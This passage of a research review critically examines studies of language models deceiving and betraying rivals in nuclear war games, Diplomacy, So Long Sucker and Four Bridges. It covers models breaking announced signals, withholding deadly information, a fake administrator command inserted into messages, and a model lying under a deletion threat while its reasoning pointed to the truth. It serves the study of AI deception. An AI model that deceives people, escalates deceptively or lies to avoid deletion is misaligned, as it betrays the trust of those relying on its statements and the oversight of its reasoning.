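Payne calls Claude's deception cunning. He reports that Claude did what it had signaled while the stakes were low, which built trust, and then regularly went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. The last column below shows an invented player for comparison.

| Level | Claude matched its signal | Claude did less | Claude did more | Invented player did more |
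|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 200** | 84% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| **200 to 500** | 27% | 3% | 70% | 70% |
| **Above 500** | 40% | 0% | 60% | 90% |

The invented player has no strategy. It announces a low action 70 per cent of the time, a middle one 20 per cent and a high one 10 per cent, then picks its action at random with the same chances. Nine in ten of its high actions follow a lower signal, because most of its signals are lower. If we sorted its turns by signal instead of by action, it would look like a habitual bluffer, because it follows nine in ten of its high signals with a milder action.

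The comparison matters if the table sorts Claude's turns by the action it took, because some of the rise from 3 per cent to 60 or 70 per cent would then be automatic. Payne doesn't say outright that the table is sorted this way, but his reference to the share of "high-level actions" that were more aggressive than announced suggests it.

The 60 per cent figure also comes from very few turns. Claude played about 190 turns, and its overall rates fit the table only if about three quarters of them were in the lowest group, a sixth in the middle and a fifteenth, or roughly a dozen, in the highest.

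Accidents may explain more of the pattern, because they happen only at nuclear levels and always push the action upward. They occurred on 46 turns, while the three models exceeded their signals about 105 times, an estimate based on the overshoot rates and the approximate number of turns each model played. Payne doesn't say whether he measured the gaps before or after accidents, but in the one game he describes turn by turn, the recorded action includes the accident. If he measured all the gaps after accidents, they could account for up to two fifths of the overshoots. The share is probably lower, because some accidents would have been too small to count as a gap.

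Claude still exceeded its signals more often than it fell short of them, while GPT-5.2 fell short more often. Accidents may affect these totals, but sorting by level doesn't.

Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging its strategy. On turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened to destroy cities (850), writing that it was "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action". The quotation compares Claude's action with the one it expected from GPT-5.2, not with its own signal, and the program requires models to explain that comparison. Games could last no more than 40 turns, so the broken signal also could not hurt Claude on a later turn.

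### What a late signal can hide

Whether any of these gaps deceived a rival depends on when the rival read the signal. Live Science, in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, reported that opponents could decide whether to trust the signals, which fits the one passage where Payne calls them communication within the turn. In his fuller account, each signal arrives a turn late. That account is the better guide, but only the published code could settle the question.

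If the fuller account is right, a nuclear strike that comes with a mild signal may still surprise the rival, but only because of what the rival saw on earlier turns. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude explaining one escalation in this way. Claude expected the rival to predict restraint from Claude's previous responses, and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". The earlier restraint was real. If Claude held back to create a false expectation, that would resemble paltering, which is misleading people with the truth. If it decided to escalate only later, it exploited a mistaken belief it had not set out to create.

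A player who understood the timing would have little reason to send a mild signal with a harsh action. A model might still do so to deceive its rival if it wrongly assumed that the rival would read the signal in time. It might also plan a mild action when writing the signal, then choose a harsh one in the separate action step. Shi and colleagues collected a plan before each announcement to tell such cases apart, but Payne did not ask the models for their own planned action before the signal.

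Claude's rivals noticed its overshoots, though he says they failed to adapt to them. By turn 7 of one game, GPT-5.2 had written that Claude kept escalating beyond its stated intent, and attributed this to poor self-control. In another assessment, it warned that Claude would skip rungs whenever doing so suited Claude. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its rivals were 43 points too low on average, but that average covers all its opponents and all turns. The published results don't show whether Claude's signals misled anyone, because they don't compare rivals' next forecasts after false signals with those after true ones.

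### What changed under a deadline

Nine of the games had no limit except the 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The win counts below leave out games between copies of the same model.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude's wins** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2's wins** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini's wins** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
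| **Claude's average action** | 187 | 198 |
| **GPT-5.2's average action** | 78 | 200 |
| **Gemini's average action** | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its average behaviour much. In one game over mineral rights, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

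Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned to avoid escalation because OpenAI rewarded answers that people rated as harmless, and that it abandoned this restraint when it faced certain defeat. He accepts that nobody outside the company can prove this. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 responded to the rules. Theory predicts that players will stop protecting their reputations when they know a round is the last, and in these games a player who was behind on the last turn would lose by doing nothing.

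The deadline was not the only difference between the two groups of games, because they also used different scenarios.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt tells the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Alliance test** | None | Allies will defect if you appear weak |
| **Power transition** (two versions) | None | A rising power is challenging a declining one |
| **Resource race** | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the end takes everything |
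| **First strike** | 15 turns | The rival may launch within hours, and whoever strikes first will probably survive |
| **Regime survival** | 20 turns | Defeat means prison or execution for your leadership |
| **Standoff** | 12 turns | Failure will be a major strategic defeat |

According to the first-strike prompt, success requires "decisive nuclear action". This wording could encourage escalation even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline mattered most because each model's style was recognisable across scenarios. He also mentions that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline. That is close to the comparison we need, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

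GPT-5.2's reversal is less likely to be due to chance, though the sample is small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, but none of the four without a deadline. If the six wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, there would be a 3 per cent chance of this. This calculation treats the games as independent, and it tests a pattern that stood out only after the games were over. A different mix of opponents can't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

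GPT-5.2's rivals were slow to anticipate how its behaviour would change near the deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was leading by 3.98 points, just over 1 point short of outright victory. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, so Claude suspected that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won outright. Claude had relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour without allowing enough for the approaching deadline, much as Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers trusted a sender who had been honest until the round that mattered most.

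### The betrayal that was an accident

Payne's main example of a model building a reputation and then exploiting it is a regime-survival game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. He argues that GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns establishing a pattern of restraint and then struck when Gemini least expected it.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17** | 175 | 175 | 175 |
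| **18** | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| **19** | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled several tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. An accident then pushed the action up three rungs to strategic nuclear war. Turn 18 was the only one of these three turns in which a chosen action didn't match its signal, because GPT-5.2 did less than it had announced.

Gemini still badly underestimated the attack. It had expected all-out conventional war, and even the strikes GPT-5.2 chose would have been far worse. But GPT-5.2 wrote privately that turn 19 had to set the conditions for turn 20, and it described the strikes as an attempt to match what Gemini was likely to do. That explanation doesn't suggest it had spent 18 turns preparing a final attack.

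In the other game where GPT-5.2 reached 1000, it had chosen 950 and an accident moved it up one rung. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. Payne explains this repeatedly, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", and in several notes he says that it chose that action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to this wording. It also notes that both games ended immediately, so we can't tell how the players would have reacted on learning that the attack was unintended.

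Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that models consider signalling when an escalation was unintended, but no model ever told its rival this. Payne suggests that the models may have preferred to stay ambiguous or may communicate badly. The theory of cheap talk gives another explanation for the silence. The rival would have little reason to believe such a claim, because a player who had escalated on purpose would also want it to look like an accident.

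Payne also finds that models blamed their rivals' accidents on bad character, and compares this with the fundamental attribution error in people. The simulation's memory system encouraged this mistake. As Payne describes it, the system would list a large enough accident under "significant past deceptions", so a model that called its rival dishonest may have been repeating that label.

In one of his examples, the model may not have made an error. Claude had exceeded its signals in four of the last five turns, and Gemini concluded that it was reckless. Even at the highest accident rate of 15 per cent, accidents alone would produce at least four such turns in five only about 0.2 per cent of the time. One of the four may well have been an accident, but Gemini had good reason to see a pattern. Gemini's problem was easier than that of Green and Porter's firms, which can never tell whether bad luck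 or cheating caused a low price.

### How often threats produced a retreat

Payne finds that nuclear threats rarely worked in these games. He counts 268 actions at the nuclear level, including announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn in 25 per cent of cases. For actions at 450 or above, he gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne applies the 25 per cent figure to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which overstates how often their use led the rival to de-escalate.

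Verbal threats had a similar record. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and 27 per cent were followed by a de-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, and their success rates were almost the same.

These figures don't show what effect the threats had, because we don't know how often rivals would have de-escalated anyway. The threats helped if rivals de-escalated on 10 per cent of other turns, but made matters worse if they did so on 40 per cent. Tingley and Walter could show that threats deterred people because they had also run their game without messages. The figures also leave out any cases where fear of nuclear weapons stopped a rival from escalating.

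The rules discouraged retreat as well. If one side launches a nuclear strike and the other steps down, the second side loses territory. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The mildest action any model took was a return to the positions held before the crisis, chosen 45 times (6.9 per cent of all choices). Concessions rank even lower on the ladder and earn nothing under the territory rule, so players who cared only about winning would have avoided them too.

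The most widely reported result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, repeats this figure but also says that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than threatening to. Both can be true because the 95 per cent figure counts games in which either side crossed the threshold. Individually, Claude crossed it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The count covers every action at 450 or above, including threats against cities, which involve no explosion. Payne notes that a state made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with a nuclear strike may be slightly lower.

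The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 was the only one in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and it lasted all 40 turns. The game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns, after nuclear escalation on turn 4. Payne uses the Claude game to argue that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But he also rates both GPT-5.2 players as highly credible, and their game was the most peaceful.

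### What the rules and the prompts reward

Several readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected to the rules of the game in *Shall we play a game?*. One pointed out that the rules don't distinguish ordinary defeat from mutual destruction, so a losing player has nothing to fear from a nuclear strike. Another wrote that players get no reward for avoiding conflict.

The score assigned to mutual destruction can determine whether a nuclear strike is the better choice. Suppose that restraint on the last turn means certain defeat, while a strike has a 50% chance of winning the game and a 10% chance of destroying both sides. If victory counts as 1 and both defeat and mutual destruction count as 0, the strike has an expected value of 0.5 and restraint has a value of 0. If mutual destruction instead counts as −20, the strike's expected value falls to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so accepting defeat is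 better.

Payne says the code doesn't specify what the models should maximise, so they may have decided for themselves how to value mutual destruction. GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines suggests that it did. The scoring gives territory to whoever escalates more, so a restrained player will lose to a less restrained one whatever either of them believes. This limits what GPT-5.2's defeats can show, though Payne takes them as evidence that rivals exploit restraint and that nuclear superiority is useless without the will to use it.

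The prompts may also have made nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. One of the Hacker News readers quotes a complaint that a prompt in the code says nuclear options need careful consideration but "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". The published scenarios contain similar language. The regime-survival prompt says that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that a leader facing national annihilation must consider every option.

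A related problem is that the prompt describes Premier Beta as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and his style as "intuitive with bravado", and says that he keeps adversaries guessing. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" partly because it wrote that its unpredictability was a deliberate tool. Several statements he quotes closely follow Beta's profile, and his notes show that one of them came from Claude, playing Beta against a copy of itself. Similarly, GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk repeats the intelligence briefing the program gives to Alpha.

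Payne has three replies to the charge that such details primed the models. He argues that some historical background is useful because it lets the models draw on what they know about strategy. Each model also played both leaders and kept its style in both roles. Finally, the same profiles led to very different behaviour, which would be unlikely if the prompts dictated the outcome.

The last two replies are good evidence that the models differed. By Payne's count, Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none. But a prompt can shift all three models in the same direction and still leave differences between them. To measure that effect, someone would have to rerun the games with a neutral description of Beta, or with a rule that rewards both sides for ending the crisis.

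Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all the findings with statistical confidence. He also gives two different figures for comeback victories, 8 of the 21 games in one place and 12 games, or 35 per cent, in another. Twelve is 35 per cent of 34, so the second figure may come from a larger set of games. He expected newer models to replace the ones he tested soon, and called for larger tournaments to see whether the patterns persist. One of his models, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), was already older than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *CoopEval*.

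### Earlier war games and the missing human players

Two war-game studies from 2024 had already raised concerns about escalation. In one, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a single model controlled all eight countries, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all much older than the models in the nuclear games. Payne reports that several of them tended to escalate.

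The other study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reproduce meaningful differences between opponents, while the models in his own games responded strongly to each rival's record.

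The nuclear games had no human players for comparison. Some Hacker News readers thought that people would also use nuclear weapons under these rules, especially if they knew it was a game. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a similar use, in which AI helps leaders explore where escalation tends to run out of control.

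Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often. But the models in his games played the leaders, so the results don't show what a model would recommend to a person who could ask questions or refuse.

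## Games of alliance and betrayal with free conversation

Payne's two leaders dealt only with each other, and every signal they sent was a step on an escalation ladder. With more players and free conversation, a player can also recruit allies, turn two rivals against each other, or make a promise too vague to break. All of this happens in the board game Diplomacy, which researchers have used for years to study trust and deception.

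### Private promises, public moves

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for provinces called supply centres, and whoever controls 18 of them, a majority, wins. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. The players then secretly write one order for each of their armies and fleets, and reveal all the orders at once.

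Players need each other because every unit has the same strength. An attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and the supporting unit can belong to another player. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden and offers to support the move from Norway. Germany agrees, and can then either keep its word or attack Norway while England expects the fleet in Sweden.

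In Diplomacy, players can talk privately before writing their orders, and everyone then sees every move. If Germany falsely promises England that it won't attack Norway, the promise can mislead England as it writes its orders, and the attack then reveals the lie to England. The other five players see the attack but don't know about the promise, so a reputation for lying can spread only through cheap talk. If England tells Russia about the betrayal, Russia has to consider that England needs an ally and might tell the same story if it were false.

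Diplomacy also has a version without messages, called Gunboat Diplomacy. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), players in that version make some moves to signal their intentions rather than for purely tactical reasons. Unlike a message, such a move uses up an order that could have done something else. One experienced player still avoids an opening that Meta's program Diplodocus favoured for Germany, because it commits him too heavily to a single alliance.

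### Cicero's changes of mind

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

Cicero kept planning and talking separate. A planning program predicted every player's moves and chose Cicero's own. For the player Cicero was talking to, it picked whichever of that player's likely moves would help Cicero most. A language model then wrote a message to fit both Cicero's moves and the ones picked for that player. It was trained on human games in which another model had labelled each message with the moves it seemed to be about. The researchers couldn't simply use the moves people went on to make as labels,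 because people lie and change their plans. They therefore trained the labelling model only on cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful.

During play, Cicero gave its language model the moves it intended to make that turn. Experts who checked the model's messages in 126 situations found that 93 per cent were consistent with the plan, even before filters removed faulty ones. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. It could therefore promise England support that it planned to give, then attack England instead because a later message from France made an attack look better.

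Mike Lewis, one of the developers of Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, Cicero, said that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*). But a 2024 analysis by Park and colleagues, cited in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), found that Cicero acted deceptively although Meta had trained it to be honest.

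Much of the dispute depends on whether keeping quiet about a new plan is dishonest. Under Sobel's definition, a promise that Cicero made sincerely and later dropped was not a lie. But England would still have been relying on outdated information, and Cicero had a reason not to correct it. Bakhtin and colleagues worried that honest messages could reveal to a player which territory Cicero was about to attack, and used the filters to reduce that risk. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief, whatever the speaker intended.

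Messages were not the main reason for Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres. Sending the most useful kind of message rather than random messages from old games added 0.2, which was within the margin of error. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, so winning at Diplomacy is poor evidence that a program deceives well.

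### How often general-purpose models broke their promises

Cicero needed special training, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary chat models play Diplomacy. (This is Alexander Duffy, not the economist who worked with Feltovich.) In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves.

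They tracked promises for four models, using eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises the second copy judged broken. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are calculated by averaging the rates for each type, weighted by how often the model made that type of promise.

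| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to interfere** | 10 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| **Not to attack, or to protect** | 19 | 34 | 29 | 49 |
| **To attack together** | 60 | 62 | 78 | 62 |
| **To support a unit or position** | 66 | 74 | 76 | 72 |
| **All promises** | 35 | 44 | 46 | 51 |

Kimi's overall rate of broken promises is high partly because 48 per cent of its promises were for joint attacks, compared with 5 per cent for Mistral. If the other models had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, all three would have broken between 45 and 48 per cent of them, and only Gemini's rate would stand out.

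All four models broke promises to attack or give support far more often than promises to leave someone alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. But a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and the weaker models often did nothing. With the original prompt, 59 per cent of Mistral's orders were for a unit to stay where it was.

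Keeping a promise of support, by contrast, requires a correctly written order. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The standard prompt listed the ways a player could support its own units, but the model had to work out how to support another player's. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but wrote an invalid order could get the same score as one that deliberately betrayed its ally.

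The software did collect information that might have separated them, by asking each model after the talks to summarise which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. The judge's instructions mention only the promises and the orders that followed, so the betrayal rates don't use this information. The question may also have suggested to the models that they could break their agreements, as Shi and colleagues' prompts may have done.

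### Promises that are hard to score

Diplomacy players are often vague. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 messages and parts of messages from human games, and only 598, or 7 per cent, fully specified the moves they were about. Half contained no intended move. The rest left out details such as which unit would move, or agreed to something without saying what.

Duffy and colleagues instruct their first judge to treat "Let's…" and "We should…" as possible promises, so a player who suggests an attack that nobody takes up could count as a traitor. Conditional offers cause a similar problem. If France promises to help Italy once Italy withdraws, and Italy doesn't withdraw, France can withhold help without breaking its promise. But the second judge is instructed to decide from France's own actions.

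The judge can also miss real betrayals. In one game, Kimi, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies. In return, it promised to move one of its own armies to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone, and it suggested that peace might follow. Italy complied, and three turns later the French army in Tuscany invaded. France had made definite promises only about Tuscany and further talks, and a judge that looked only at the next set of orders would not have seen the invasion.

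To check the judge, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o at three levels of randomness on 50 messages. The verdicts agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68 per cent agreement. All three judges were also the same model, so they could agree and still be wrong.

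Errors of this kind also make models look more alike. Suppose a judge mistakes one in six broken promises for kept ones, and one in six kept promises for broken ones. A model that broke 20 per cent of its promises would appear to break 30 per cent, while one that broke 50 per cent would still appear to break 50 per cent.

Another of their experiments tested whether models believe each other. Every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the prompt told Turkey to win them over in one turn by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a fake command from an administrator, inserted into the message, succeeded 31 per cent of the time. But the listeners were all copies of Mistral Small, and success meant only that they stopped labelling Turkey an enemy. The experiment didn't measure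 whether they treated it better.

Negotiation may even have hurt the performance of a strong player, OpenAI's o3. It scored about the same as Kimi when models could negotiate, but did significantly better without messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory.

### What a third player makes possible

In Diplomacy, two players can both gain from an alliance because someone else loses, but in a two-player game, one side's gains usually come from the other. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes such a game, a war between two models that can send each other free-form messages. Across all matches, the models sent 1,804 of these messages but accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefire offers.

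Distrust can't explain the refusals of peace, because an accepted offer ended the game immediately. Each side then got 1 point, compared with 3 for a win. If a defeat is worth nothing, a player should refuse whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one third. In an even contest, both players may think their chance is that high.

### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player who matches the colour of the chip below captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips needs another player's help to stay in the game, so players need allies even though only the last one left wins.

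*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 162 games that language models played in January 2026, with 15,736 decisions and 4,768 messages. The article is self-published and has not been peer reviewed. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Its main finding is that GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of short games and 10 per cent of long ones, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9 to 90 per cent. The article attributes this to Gemini's manipulation building up over a longer game.

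The more detailed results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, which separate games with messages from silent ones, don't support that explanation. The game counts below are calculated from the percentages and the total.

| Games won, per cent | Short, silent | Short, with messages | Long, silent | Long, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 9 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| **GPT-OSS** | 67 | 33 | 20 | 10 |
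| **Qwen3** | 19 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Kimi** | 5 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| **Number of games** | 43 | 43 | 10 | 10 |

The headline compares short silent games with long games that had messages. When the models could talk, Gemini was already slightly ahead in the short games. The clear reversal between short and long games came in the silent ones, where no model could deceive another with words. Gemini may have been better at planning over about 54 turns than over 17.

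Messages seemed to help Gemini in the short games, where it won 15 times with them and 4 times without. The difference was much smaller in the long games, where it won 9 times with messages and 7 times without. It is also unclear from these figures whether Gemini used messages to deceive its opponents or to cooperate with them.

Gemini's most striking tactic was an "alliance bank". Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips, promised to return them once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. If Gemini never meant to return the chips, the promise was a lie in the sense used here, although the article claims that Gemini "never technically lied".

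The article also reports 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its messages. In one, Gemini privately planned to betray Blue after eliminating Yellow, while telling Yellow that they could both win. Apart Research attributes 41 of the cases to Gemini, 38 to Kimi, 19 to Qwen3 and 9 to GPT-OSS. The last figure is puzzling because GPT-OSS never used the tool for private notes. Even for the other models, such a contradiction may not prove intent.

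The count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" is weaker evidence. It equals the combined total for "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating". Telling an opponent to look at the board would be honest advice if the opponent had misread it.

In 16 further games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never mentioned an alliance bank, but they mentioned taking turns, or "rotation", 377 times, compared with 12 times in the mixed games. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. That is possible, but copies of one model are also likely to make and accept the same proposals without judging each other's strength. The article also points out that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but that would be true on average however they behaved, since every game had one winner among four copies.

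The follow-up, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports that people playing against the models on a public website won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88 per cent. Gemini won only 3.7 per cent of its games against them, so its earlier success depended heavily on its opponents. When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86 per cent of the time. Random targeting would have given 67 per cent, because two of its three opponents were models.

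Visitors finished only about a tenth of the games they started, which could inflate the human win rate if losing players tended to leave. The article dismisses this possibility because few of those who left had been eliminated. But in 98 per cent of the abandoned games nobody had been eliminated yet, and players can often tell they are losing before anyone is eliminated.

### When silence counts as deception

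Casey and colleagues used a more careful method to score free conversation. In their game, Four Bridges, four models talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 to choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two agents sharing one earn 1 point each, and larger groups earn nothing. An agent that chooses the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. The program tells one agent which room is the death room and that this information is secret. The others don't know that anyone has it. There is only one round, so agents have no reputation to protect.

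Three judge models labelled individual messages without knowing the agents' roles, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined each judge's labels with what had happened in the game to produce a verdict, and the three verdicts agreed in 346 of 392 games. In a sample of 24 games, human annotators agreed with the final verdict 91 per cent of the time on whether the informed agent had been honest, deceptive or a mixture of both.

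By this measure, the informed agent was deceptive in 73 per cent of games. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Only one of the 392 games was classified as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. The two Claude models usually suggested the deadly room to someone else. In 69 per cent of its games, Grok stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another agent there. If those games didn't count as deceptive, Grok's rate would fall from 100 to 31 per cent. Slow models send fewer messages because the game doesn't wait for them, which may also explain some of the silence.

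In another version, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models (from 90 per cent to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol). But the number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, and in nearly all of them the informed agent denied knowing anything. Staying silent is harder when others are asking questions, so an agent that wants to keep the secret has to lie. Shi and colleagues likewise found that agents mostly withheld information when they didn't have to announce a plan.

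Honest warnings also had little effect in the original version. At least one other agent entered the deadly room in 81 per cent of the games in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95 per cent of the other games. The listeners had some reason to doubt a warning, because they didn't know that anyone had special information, and an agent that wanted a food room to itself would gain by calling it deadly. When they knew that one of them was informed, someone entered the deadly room in only 1 of the 229 games in which the informed agent was honest.

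## Whether private reasoning shows an intent to deceive

Casey and colleagues' method can label an agent deceptive without establishing what it was trying to do. Private text seems to offer more direct evidence of intent, as when a model writes "defect" in a plan that only the researchers will read and then tells its rival "I will cooperate". Shi and colleagues' premeditation rate counts such mismatches but does not consider the model's reasons for them.

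If the plan in the private text was genuine, the announcement was a lie in Sobel's sense, but showing an intent to deceive requires more. The private text has to reflect what drives the model's choices, and the model has to represent what its rival believes and choose its message to change that belief. A model that says "cooperate" only because announcements usually sound friendly would produce the same mismatch between message and plan as one trying to mislead its rival.

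### What intent would require

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines belief, intention and deception by how an agent would behave if circumstances were different. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies these definitions to a small war game. Suppose Ana's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only she knows which. She defends or retreats, and Bo sees this before deciding whether to attack. He wants to attack only a weak army. Ana gets 2 points if he doesn't attack. She also gets 1 point if she defends with a strong army or retreats with a weak one.

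In equilibrium, Ana always defends and Bo attacks only if she retreats. When her army is weak, she deceives him, because three conditions hold:

- **She intends to cause his decision.** Defending earns her 2 points, while retreating would earn her 1 because he would attack. If he were certain not to attack, she would retreat and get 3. She therefore defends in order to stop him attacking.
- **He has a false belief.** An agent believes a statement, on this definition, if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true and would have acted differently had it seen that it was false. Bo holds back, as he would if he knew her army was strong, and he would attack if he knew it was weak.
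- **She does not share that belief.**

The conclusion is the same under Sobel's definition. After Ana defends, Bo's belief is a weighted average, with a weight of one tenth on what he would have believed if she had retreated and nine tenths on certainty that her army is strong.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, state the condition for intention more generally. An agent that follows policy π intends an outcome *o* if there is another policy π′ for which

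E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *o* guaranteed]

and guaranteeing only part of *o* would not be enough. *U* is the agent's payoff, so in the war game the condition is 2 ≤ 3. Researchers can test for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana".

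*AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour, whether or not the sender intended this. This is easier to test than intent, but it doesn't show whether the sender meant to deceive. The GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma planned their false announcements, yet under this definition they would hardly count as deceptive once the others had stopped trusting them.

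### Whether the text reports what drives the choice

As Shi and colleagues warn, a model's private plan may not reflect what produced its choice. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, found cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match its final answer. They asked QwQ-32b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, yes-or-no questions about facts in six subject areas. When they threatened it in the prompt with deletion for telling the truth, it lied at least 60 per cent of the time in every area. When they told it only that it could choose to lie or be honest, it never lied.

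Wang and colleagues then compared the model's activations under the threat with those under a neutral prompt, and extracted the main direction along which they differed. When the prompt merely allowed lying, adding this direction to layers 39 to 55 of the model's 64 raised the rate of lying from zero to 40 per cent. Sometimes the model reached an honest answer in its reasoning after long deliberation and then lied anyway, so someone reading the reasoning would have expected the truth. Because the researchers were altering the model's activations, the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

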